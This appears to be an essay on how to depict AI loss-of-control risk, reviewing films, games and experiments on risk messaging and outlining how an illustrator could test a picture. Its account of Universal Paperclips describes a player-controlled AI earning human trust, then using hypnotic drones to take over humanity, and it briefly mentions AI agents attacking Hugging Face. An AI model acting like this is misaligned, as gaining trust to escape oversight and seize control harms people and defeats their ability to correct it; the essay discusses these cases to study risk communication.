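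The authors replied that a detailed forecast is easier to criticise and improve than a vague one, and they encouraged others to write alternatives. In early 2026 they graded their own predictions for 2025. They estimated that their numerical measures of progress had advanced at roughly 65 per cent of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on track. At that pace, the committee's decision would move from October 2027 to about February 2029, though this is a crude adjustment because progress can speed up. The authors were also judging their own work, and the grades cover only the opening of the story, while most of the dispute is about what comes later. Still, few makers of frightening films publish anything comparable, and illustrators could copy the practice by dating each forecast and checking it later.

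### A documentary about not knowing

*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, by Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell, was probably the most prominent documentary on AI risk in 2026. It opened at Sundance in January and in American cinemas in March. In the film, Roher is about to become a father and wants to know what sort of world his child will live in. He talks to people who expect catastrophe, people who expect great benefits, and the heads of leading AI companies.

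The pregnancy gives the subject a deadline and a person the audience can care about, which it otherwise lacks. It also reduces psychological distance, since "the child will be ten in 2036" is easier to grasp than "within a decade". Because Roher is uncertain, the film can include disagreement without a narrator who settles it. Some reviewers found him too gentle with the executives, which matters in a story about control because they make many of the decisions. The film also shows Roher's opinion changing more than it shows decisions passing to machines.

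### Handing over the work in *Universal Paperclips*

In October 2017, the game designer Frank Lantz released *Universal Paperclips*, a browser game based on Nick Bostrom's thought experiment. It consists almost entirely of buttons and numbers. The player is the AI and begins by clicking a button that makes one paperclip.

| Stage | What the player does | What runs without the player |
|---|---|---|
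| Business | Sets the price, buys wire, chooses upgrades | First the clicking, later also wire purchases |
| Earth | Builds drones, factories and power plants, and balances them | Gathering matter and turning it into clips |
| Space | Divides a limited number of points between the abilities of self-copying probes | Exploring, copying, building and making clips |

In the business stage of Universal Paperclips, the player is glad to hand over each task. Clicking is tedious, so the player buys machines that do it. Wire keeps running out, so the player buys a program that orders more. The human owners grant the AI "trust" as it reaches production targets, and the player uses this to add processors and memory. Curing cancer earns more trust. Eventually the player has enough trust to release the HypnoDrones, which bring humanity under the AI's control. Money and customers then disappear from the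 screen, because the AI no longer needs them.

The player mostly balances quantities in the Earth stage and watches numbers grow in the space stage. Some probes drift from their original goal and turn against the player, so the AI has its own control problem. When the universe has no matter left, the player can dismantle the probes, the factories and finally the AI's own memory for material, and make the last few clips by hand with the original button.

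In the game Universal Paperclips, the player acts out instrumental convergence instead of just hearing about it, as a film viewer might. She cures cancer and releases the drones for the same reason, to make more paperclips, and she may not notice what she has done to humanity until the customers are gone. She also learns how delegation feels, because each step removes a chore she was glad to lose.

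Lantz's Universal Paperclips is less good at showing why people would trust an AI so much, since the humans appear only as a number. Players also have to release the HypnoDrones to reach the rest of the game, so they can't find out whether the humans could have prevented the AI's takeover.

Two games among the contest's runners-up show other difficulties. In *Ctrl+Cmd*, the player runs a technology company and balances its AI's abilities against the effects on society. One judge enjoyed it but noticed that nearly every advance seemed to lower the benefit to humanity, and was confused about how risks led to harms. *This Is Not A Game* is a quiz, and another judge wanted it to explain the correct answers too. Players learn whatever the rules reward, so the designer has to explain the reasons for the rules.

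A game about a benefits office could cast the player as an official with 480 minutes a day and a growing queue. Each piece of software would save time, and the player could remove any of it, but doing so would get harder as colleagues left and skills faded. Eventually an applicant would appeal, and the player would try to find out why the software had rejected her claim. Such a game would show the difference between delegation and loss of control in a way a film can't, because the player could try to take the decision back.

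Nicky Case's *AI Safety for Fleshy Humans*, a web series that began in 2024, is much less interactive than *Universal Paperclips*. It is an illustrated essay with a recurring robot catboy maid character, notes that readers can open, and flashcards. The cartoon robot is silly enough that nobody will mistake it for a forecast, although it still gives software a face. Case can explain the causes that players of the game have to infer, and can present objections and proposed solutions. The flashcards also help readers remember what misalignment means, a term that Lantz's players may not learn even if they remember the experience strongly.

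### Vivid victims

*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* summarises an experiment Tabi Ward led on stories about AI risks. Ward and her colleagues wrote short texts about risks such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and AI-designed chemical weapons. Each text had two versions, one about a single victim and one giving statistics on the scale of the problem. The 1,794 participants, from the United States, Britain and Australia, each read one text and rated their concern about AI risks before and after.

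Concern rose with both kinds of text, and slightly more with single victims. The difference was 0.06 points on the rating scale. Participants found the single-victim stories more vivid, and a statistical analysis attributed most of the difference in concern to this. How controllable the risk seemed made no clear contribution. (The caption under the researchers' own chart has it backwards and calls the single-victim stories less vivid, a good reason to check a chart against the text before copying it.)

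The study only weakly supports making a film about loss of control. The researchers randomly assigned the type of victim but not how vivid participants found the story, so something else about the single-victim stories could explain the link. Most of the texts came from news reports, and none of the risks they named was a gradual loss of control. The text about a nerve agent was hypothetical but the most compelling, which suggests that an event needn't have happened to seem vivid. However, it included a weapon and a victim, which are often absent when people delegate decisions to machines.

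One commenter on the same post doubted that the result applied to extinction from AI and thought that very specific scenarios could backfire. Another commenter, on a second copy of the post, argued that raising concern is a poor goal unless people also understand something true about the problem, and one of the researchers agreed that the outcome they had measured was imprecise.

A single victim can also draw attention away from the institution. In experiments with American television news in the 1980s, the political scientist Shanto Iyengar found that viewers were more likely to hold the poor responsible for their poverty after seeing reports about individual poor people than after seeing reports about poverty in general. A film about the loan applicant should therefore also trace her score back to SCHUFA and the bank, or viewers may wonder what she did wrong.

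### *The Day After*

The closest precedent for illustrating AI risk to a mass audience is probably *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. About 100 million Americans watched it on 20 November 1983. Film-makers had to imagine nuclear war, as they have to imagine loss of control. The film concentrates on ordinary families and doesn't make clear which side fired first.

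Supporters and opponents of nuclear weapons both expected the television film *The Day After* (1983) to change public opinion. William Adams and colleagues (1986) compared national telephone surveys from just before and just after the broadcast and found hardly any shift in opinions on nuclear issues. The comparison could have missed part of the film's influence, because weeks of publicity may have affected people before the first survey. It could also have missed slow effects, or changes in different viewers that cancelled each other out. The broadcaster followed the film with a studio debate that included Carl Sagan and Henry Kissinger, so the second survey didn't measure the effect of the film alone.

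A national survey also can't detect an effect on one powerful viewer. Ronald Reagan had seen the film at Camp David in October, and wrote in his diary that it "left me greatly depressed". In 1987 he signed a treaty with the Soviet Union to eliminate a class of nuclear missiles, but the diary doesn't show that the film influenced his decision.

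## What tests of pictures and messages have found

Surveys found hardly any change in opinions on nuclear issues after *The Day After*, although the film drew an enormous audience and depressed a president. Whether it succeeded depends on what it was meant to do. Discussions of pictures and messages often confuse four outcomes:

- **Attention** means that people notice a picture and look at it for more than a moment.
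- **Comprehension** means that they can say correctly what it shows, for instance who makes a decision.
- **Concern** means that they think a risk is likely or serious.
- **Willingness to act** means that they would do something about the risk, such as sign a petition.

A picture can achieve some of these four without the others. An android with a gun attracts attention and may cause concern, but it gives people the wrong idea of how they would lose control of machines. A viewer of another picture may understand that software refused someone a loan and think the refusal was right. Comprehension is probably the only one of the four that people who fear loss of control and people who think that fear is exaggerated can both want.

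Each outcome also needs its own measure. LSE's *How climate movements can use social media* (2026) describes an experiment with the campaign group Extinction Rebellion UK that reached over 350,000 Facebook users. Each user was randomly assigned one version of an advertisement for local climate events, with pictures of protests, of floods or of diverse groups of people. A study like this can measure attention and even action, because people either respond to an advertisement or scroll past, but it can't measure what they understood. Most experiments on AI pay people to look and then ask for their opinions, so they can't measure whether people would otherwise notice the material or act on it.

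### Frightening pictures with and without words

In March 2020, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues tested pictures of AI on a nationally representative sample of 1,936 American adults (*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, 2021). Each person saw a short definition of AI with one of four texts and one of four sets of pictures, both chosen at random.

One group saw no pictures. Another saw an Amazon Echo Dot speaker and the logo of Siri, Apple's voice assistant. A third saw two friendly-looking household robots, and the last saw a Terminator robot with the Skynet logo, along with Ultron, the villain of an *Avengers* film. Participants then rated their support for developing AI, spending public money on AI research, and banning AI. Each person's score was the average of the three answers, with the answer about a ban reversed, on a scale from 0 (strong opposition to AI) to 4 (strong support).

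| Text beside the definition | Average support |
|---|---|
| None | 2.50 |
| AI can improve lives and solve many problems | 2.59 |
| AI brings dangers and could end humanity | 2.41 |
| Both statements | 2.55 |

The only reliable difference was between the hopeful text and the alarming one. Its effect size (d), which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers, was 0.17. That is small. If someone picked one reader of each text at random, the reader of the hopeful text would be the more supportive of the two about 55 per cent of the time. Neither text differed reliably from no text at all. (The article also gives an overall average of 2.65, which doesn't fit these four figures.)

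The pictures made no reliable difference by themselves but had a small effect in combination with the texts. Support was highest (2.70) among people who saw the voice assistants with the hopeful text and lowest (2.22) among those who saw the film villains with the alarming text.

The gap of almost half a point is less impressive than it looks because it compares the highest and lowest averages among 16 groups. With about 120 people in each group, those two averages would typically differ by about 0.3 points even if the texts and pictures had no effect. Still, both came from groups whose text and picture agreed, which fits the researchers' suggestion that people didn't know what to conclude from the pictures until the text told them. The Skynet logo, for example, means nothing to someone who hasn't seen the films.

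This gives editors reason to judge a picture together with its headline and caption. A Terminator still may affect readers' opinions less than critics fear when it runs above a calm article about lending software, and more when it runs above an article predicting extinction.

The experiment has some large gaps. Participants saw the pictures once, and nobody asked them about loss of control or checked what they had understood. It took place more than two years before ChatGPT came out, when most people knew AI from films and voice assistants. People who now use a chatbot every day might take the Terminator less seriously, or more seriously after the incidents of 2026. Experiments that change only the picture of AI still seem to be rare, so the result remains important. The Charles Koch Foundation, which supports free-market causes, paid for the study, though the researchers take sole responsibility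 for its design and conclusions.

### Warm chatbots and precise ones

*Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* (Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger, 2026) reports two online experiments run in Germany in August 2025. In one, 862 people read a news article about a study in which a chatbot answered patients' questions better than doctors did. Half the articles stressed progress and half stressed risks. Each article also described the chatbot either plainly, as human-like (warm and empathetic) or as machine-like (precise and objective).

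Readers rated their trust in the system from 1 to 7. The table compares each version with the risk article that had a plain description, by adding up the effects in the researchers' statistical model.

| Article | Plain description | Human-like description | Machine-like description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0 (baseline) | +0.28 | +0.48 |
| Progress | +0.43 | +0.31 | +0.43 |

Trust was noticeably lower for the risk article with the plain description than for the other five versions, which were close together. So the warning lowered trust mainly when nothing in the system's description offset it. Calling the chatbot precise seems to have been enough to cancel the warning. The figure for human-like wording under the risk frame is less certain than the others, because it was no longer statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests. A caption that warns about a lending score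 but calls the score "objective" can weaken its own warning in the same way.

In the other experiment, 868 people read an article about AI and labour shortages that again stressed either progress or risk, then talked to a chatbot about a different subject. Some got "Kai", which had a human portrait and a friendly manner, and others got "InfoBot", which had a picture of a computer chip and gave terse answers. People felt more of a personal connection with Kai, by about half a point on the seven-point scale, but didn't trust it more. This matches the earlier finding that people who watched a video about AI companions attributed more of a mind to AI without consistently trusting it more. Because the name, portrait and manner all changed together, it's unclear how much the portrait contributed.

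Silva Luna and colleagues had planned to exclude participants who gave the same answer to every question in more than one block. That would have removed about three-quarters of them, so before analysing the data they relaxed the rule to five blocks. Identical answers can be sincere, but many online survey participants are probably not concentrating very hard, which is a problem for anyone planning a test because it makes small effects harder to find.

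### Before and after a warning

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch group that tries to reduce the risk of human extinction by informing the public, tested seven news items about AI on 350 Americans in April 2023. Each participant read or watched one item, such as an *Economist* video about AI going rogue, and answered the same questions before and after.

Concern rose after every item, by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a 0-to-10 scale. The average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose by 4 to 11 percentage points. Participants also listed three things that might cause extinction. Depending on the item, about 30 to 52 per cent of them added AI to the list or moved it up.

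These surveys had no control group of people who answered the same questions twice but saw something unrelated in between, so it is unclear how much of the change came from the news item. People asked about extinction before and after a video about AI can guess what the researchers hope to hear. They may also list AI afterwards only because they remember the video. The surveys measured the change within minutes, so they do not show whether it lasted.

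The Existential Risk Observatory suggests that trusted outlets such as *The Economist* had more effect than Fox News. But only 50 people saw each item, and the items differed in much more than their outlet. One of the Fox items, for example, was about the White House's response to concerns about AI and gave little warning of the risks.

Its comparison over time is more interesting because it uses answers that people gave before they were shown anything. The share of participants who mentioned AI as a possible cause of extinction rose from 6.9 per cent in December 2022 to 12.3 per cent in April 2023. The group describes this as growth of 178 per cent, but it is 78 per cent. The rise still suggests that a few months of news about ChatGPT led some people to think of AI as a possible cause of extinction without any campaign.

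Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, used the same method at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Nate Soares gave the talk himself. He heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote the book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so he had an obvious interest in the result. About 180 people came, and 89 completed both surveys.

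After the talk, the median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 per cent. But 61 per cent of participants gave the same answer both times, so a chart of the two medians alone would exaggerate the talk's effect. Participants chose from seven ranges, so a few people moving up could push the median from the middle of one range to the middle of the next. The average rose much less, from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent.

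People new to the subject changed their estimates most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and nobody raised it. This could mean that the talk taught newcomers something, or that people are easier to sway when they haven't heard the counterarguments. Neither survey tested whether people understood the argument better afterwards.

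### Messages that people say would move them

Campaigners usually want people to act as well as worry. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them most likely to take action, such as contacting a representative. The study tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four of the messages and chose the most and least compelling.

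Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about existential risk ranked last overall, and last or second to last in most age and political groups. The researchers conclude that campaigners should talk about concrete harms that affect people's own lives.

The method forces people to choose, so they can't call everything important. But it only ranks the messages, so the one in last place might still persuade many people who saw it alone, and the winner might persuade hardly anyone. Participants also didn't have to sign or send anything. Three messages are too few to represent a theme. A single line about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real sharply lowered the average for mental health, and a badly written message about extinction could have lowered that theme's average in the same way.

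The researchers are open about wanting to mobilise the public in favour of regulating AI. Two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, which promotes public engagement with AI risks, and another works for the campaign agency Blue State. They therefore have a reason to look for messages that stir people up, but no obvious reason to want messages about extinction to do worse than others.

The themes that worry people most may also differ from those that move them to act. In the researchers' own focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw them as a political issue, and thought retraining was up to them. Teneo's *Persuasion with Precision* (2026) claims that safety, misuse, fraud and loss of control now worry British people and politicians more than jobs do. Teneo is a consultancy that advises companies on winning public arguments about AI, so it benefits if clients think opinion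 has shifted and can shift again. Both findings can be right, since people in different countries answered different questions, and a person may worry most about one thing but write to her representative about another.

In March 2026, Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest and campaigns, tried to test something closer to real action. Its funding request for the trial was titled *How to mobilize people on AI risk*.

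*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a blog post by a technology founder who wants stronger regulation, summarises a trial in which researchers randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI, then measured their willingness to act. On an index where environmental harms scored 100, job losses scored 58 and human extinction scored 14. More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

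This is better evidence than a ranking because it includes an actual signature, but it is second-hand, and the post doesn't explain how the index works. A score of 14 doesn't mean that 14 per cent of people would act. The post also reports that anger was the only emotion that predicted action. That doesn't prove making people angry would make them act, because people who already wanted to protest may have been angrier.

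Similarly, in an experiment by the economist Brodeur and others, negative messages about AI's environmental impact increased support for regulation, and it hardly mattered whether they came from a scientist or a journalist.

Focus groups can show why a message fails. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on two rounds that Engagious, an American firm that tests political messages, held with conservative and liberal men and women. In a dial test, people turn a dial as they listen to show how they feel about each passage. The July script argued that people should fear catastrophe because the heads of AI companies had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The August script replaced the warnings with the story of OpenAI's agents attacking Hugging Face, and participants stopped treating the danger as far-fetched.

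This supports using recorded events in pictures of loss of control. But the August script had other changes, and the summary gives no participant numbers and describes no control group. It names no client, but its stated goal was a convincing case for safety rules, and it dismisses the rival script's arguments as weak. The Hugging Face story also led people to mention the Terminator and *2001*, perhaps because the script mentioned Hollywood. Viewers may therefore think of robots even when an illustration shows none.

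Engagious also found that people supported six proposed policies whether or not they worried about future catastrophe, so people don't always have to be concerned about the worst case to be willing to act.

### Fear and something to do about it

Most research on frightening messages comes from health campaigns. The communication researcher Kim Witte (1992) proposed that people who see such a message judge how serious the danger is for them and whether they can do anything effective about it. If they think they can, they try to reduce the danger. Otherwise they try to reduce their fear, for example by looking away or deciding the message is exaggerated.

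Leventhal, Singer and Jones (1965) gave Yale students booklets about tetanus, some with alarming photographs of patients. Some students also received a campus map with the health centre marked and suggestions for fitting a visit into their week. About 28 per cent of the students given these got vaccinated, compared with about 3 per cent of the others. The more frightening booklets worried students more but did not make them more likely to get vaccinated. The groups were small, but the result suggests that a practical picture, such as a map, can do more to prompt action than a frightening one.

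Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015) combined results from 248 groups of participants and found that frightening messages influenced attitudes, intentions and behaviour, with an average effect size of 0.29. The effect was about twice as large when the message told people they could do something about the danger. The team found no conditions in which fear reliably backfired, so the common advice never to frighten people is too strong.

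Studies of climate pictures are less encouraging. O'Neill and Nicholson-Cole (2009) found that dramatic, frightening pictures attracted attention but often left people feeling helpless or remote from the problem. O'Neill and colleagues (2013) had people in Britain, the United States and Australia sort climate photographs. Pictures of impacts such as floods made the subject seem important but made people feel less able to do anything about it, while pictures of things like solar panels and home insulation made them feel more able. Climate Visuals recommends pairing emotionally powerful pictures with a possible response. The Stanford Daily (2026) reports that a much larger Stanford study, which tested 17 kinds of message on 31,324 Americans, found that positive messaging drives collective climate action.

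AI risk is harder to illustrate because viewers have no equivalent of a clinic to go to. In the loan case, an illustrator can draw a real response, such as the applicant's complaint or the court that heard her case. Permanent loss of control has no response by definition, so the picture has to show an earlier point, when people could still act. For instance, it could show a bank deciding whether to keep the last employees who know how to assess a loan without software. The response also has to exist, because a drawing of an official pressing an off switch gives false reassurance if the law requiring that switch is only a proposal and nobody has built one.

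Trippenbach and colleagues instead use terror management theory to explain why messages about extinction do badly. The theory holds that reminders of death make people defend their existing beliefs. But Klein and colleagues (2022) repeated a classic experiment on this theory in 21 laboratories and found no sign of the effect. It seems at least as likely that the messages do badly because they give people nothing to do, though nobody appears to have tested the two explanations against each other with pictures of AI.

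### Do pictures of catastrophe distract from present harms?

Some critics object to pictures of future catastrophe even if they are accurate and well drawn. They argue that attention is limited and that dramatic future scenarios draw it away from duller present harms, such as biased decisions or surveillance, and from the people suffering from them. Companies may even benefit, because lawmakers busy with superintelligence have less time for products already on sale.

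In 2023 an editorial in *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The House of Lords warned that apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, which adds that the overlooked harms may fall hardest on poorer countries. At a conference in November 2025, Meredith Whittaker, who runs the messaging service Signal, said that AI was "already killing us today" through unemployment, surveillance, disinformation and concentrated power. *Expert views about missing AI narratives* extends this criticism to storytelling. One expert interviewed for it said that vivid thought experiments about advanced AI are easy to talk about but aren't necessarily the greatest risk.

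*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), which quotes Whittaker, adds that none of the developments needed for an AI catastrophe, including strategic misalignment, had happened. The agents that attacked Hugging Face the following summer make that claim harder to defend, though they did not cause a catastrophe. The distraction argument doesn't depend on that claim, because a real danger can also distract people from another one.

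Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about AI's existential risks distracts people from its present harms. They ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Each participant saw five news headlines with opening lines, all about either existential risks, present harms or benefits, except for a control group that saw no headlines. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely the harms were and how much they would matter.

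Headlines about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which people considered more likely than catastrophe whatever they had read. The only sign of distraction was in the second experiment, where people who had read about existential risk thought present harms would matter less, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. That drop was borderline statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment.

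The study is good evidence that worrying about future risks doesn't stop readers from caring about present ones. But it used headlines without pictures, and a vivid image might distract readers more. People could also rate every harm as very worrying, whereas in real life their attention is limited. Hoes qualified the finding, telling the University of Zurich that the discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

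Institutions have to choose which AI risks to focus on, even if readers don't. An article usually has one picture at the top, so an editor who shows a ruined city there can't also show a woman refused a loan. A parliamentary committee with only one free afternoon can't devote it to both superintelligence and credit scores. Hoes and Gilardi measured readers' opinions, so their results can't show effects on political agendas, research funding or regulators' attention.

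*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds largely unsupported the claim that talk of existential risk has distracted political leaders from present harms, because attention to those harms has not fallen and has sometimes grown alongside such talk. That is evidence against a simple version of the argument, but attention to present harms might have grown even faster without the competition. To test this, researchers could count the hearings, grants and front-page pictures that present harms received before and after periods when a warning about extinction dominated the news. An illustrator can avoid some of the conflict by choosing a subject that belongs to both debates. For example, a picture of an official who can no longer check the software's decisions shows a harm today and how people might lose control later.

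### A test an illustrator could run

Few of these studies asked people what they had understood. A picture of delegation should make clear who decides and who can reverse the decision, and an illustrator can test it by asking viewers those two questions.

Suppose she has drawn the loan case. She writes a plain caption, such as "A bank refused this loan because of a score from another company's software. The bank or a court can reverse the refusal." She then recruits people online and randomly shows half of them the caption alone and half the caption with the picture. Both groups spend a few minutes on an unrelated task, so that they can't just copy the caption, and then answer the questions in their own words. Before looking at any answers, she writes down what counts as correct. Two people who don't know who saw the picture then mark the answers.

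Suppose half of the people who saw only the caption answer both questions correctly. To detect a rise to 60 per cent with the picture, she needs about 385 people in each group, or 770 in all. This number depends on two conventional choices:

- A significance level of 5 per cent means that if the picture made no difference, the test would wrongly report one in about 5 of 100 repetitions.
- A power of 80 per cent means that if the picture really did raise the share from 50 to 60 per cent, the test would detect it in about 80 of 100 repetitions.

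Detecting smaller improvements takes many more people. For a rise from 50 to 55 per cent, she would need about 1,560 in each group. She could also add a question about concern at the end to find out whether the picture makes people more worried. Detecting an effect of d = 0.17, the difference between the hopeful and alarming texts in the experiment by Bingaman and colleagues, takes about 545 people per group. A test with 50 people in each group would probably miss either effect, so finding no difference would not show that the picture had failed.

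She could show another group the same caption with a stock picture of a robot behind the bank's counter. That group might do well on the question of who decides, because the robot is easy to notice, but badly on who can reverse the decision, because the picture shows no court or bank manager. Scoring the two questions separately would reveal this. It would also show whether her own drawing makes delegation look like loss of control, since people who got that impression would answer that nobody can reverse the refusal.

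Before paying for hundreds of answers, she can show the drawing without its caption to ten people who don't know the story. If seven of them think the applicant is applying for a job, she needs to redraw it, though ten people are too few to measure a rise of 10 percentage points.
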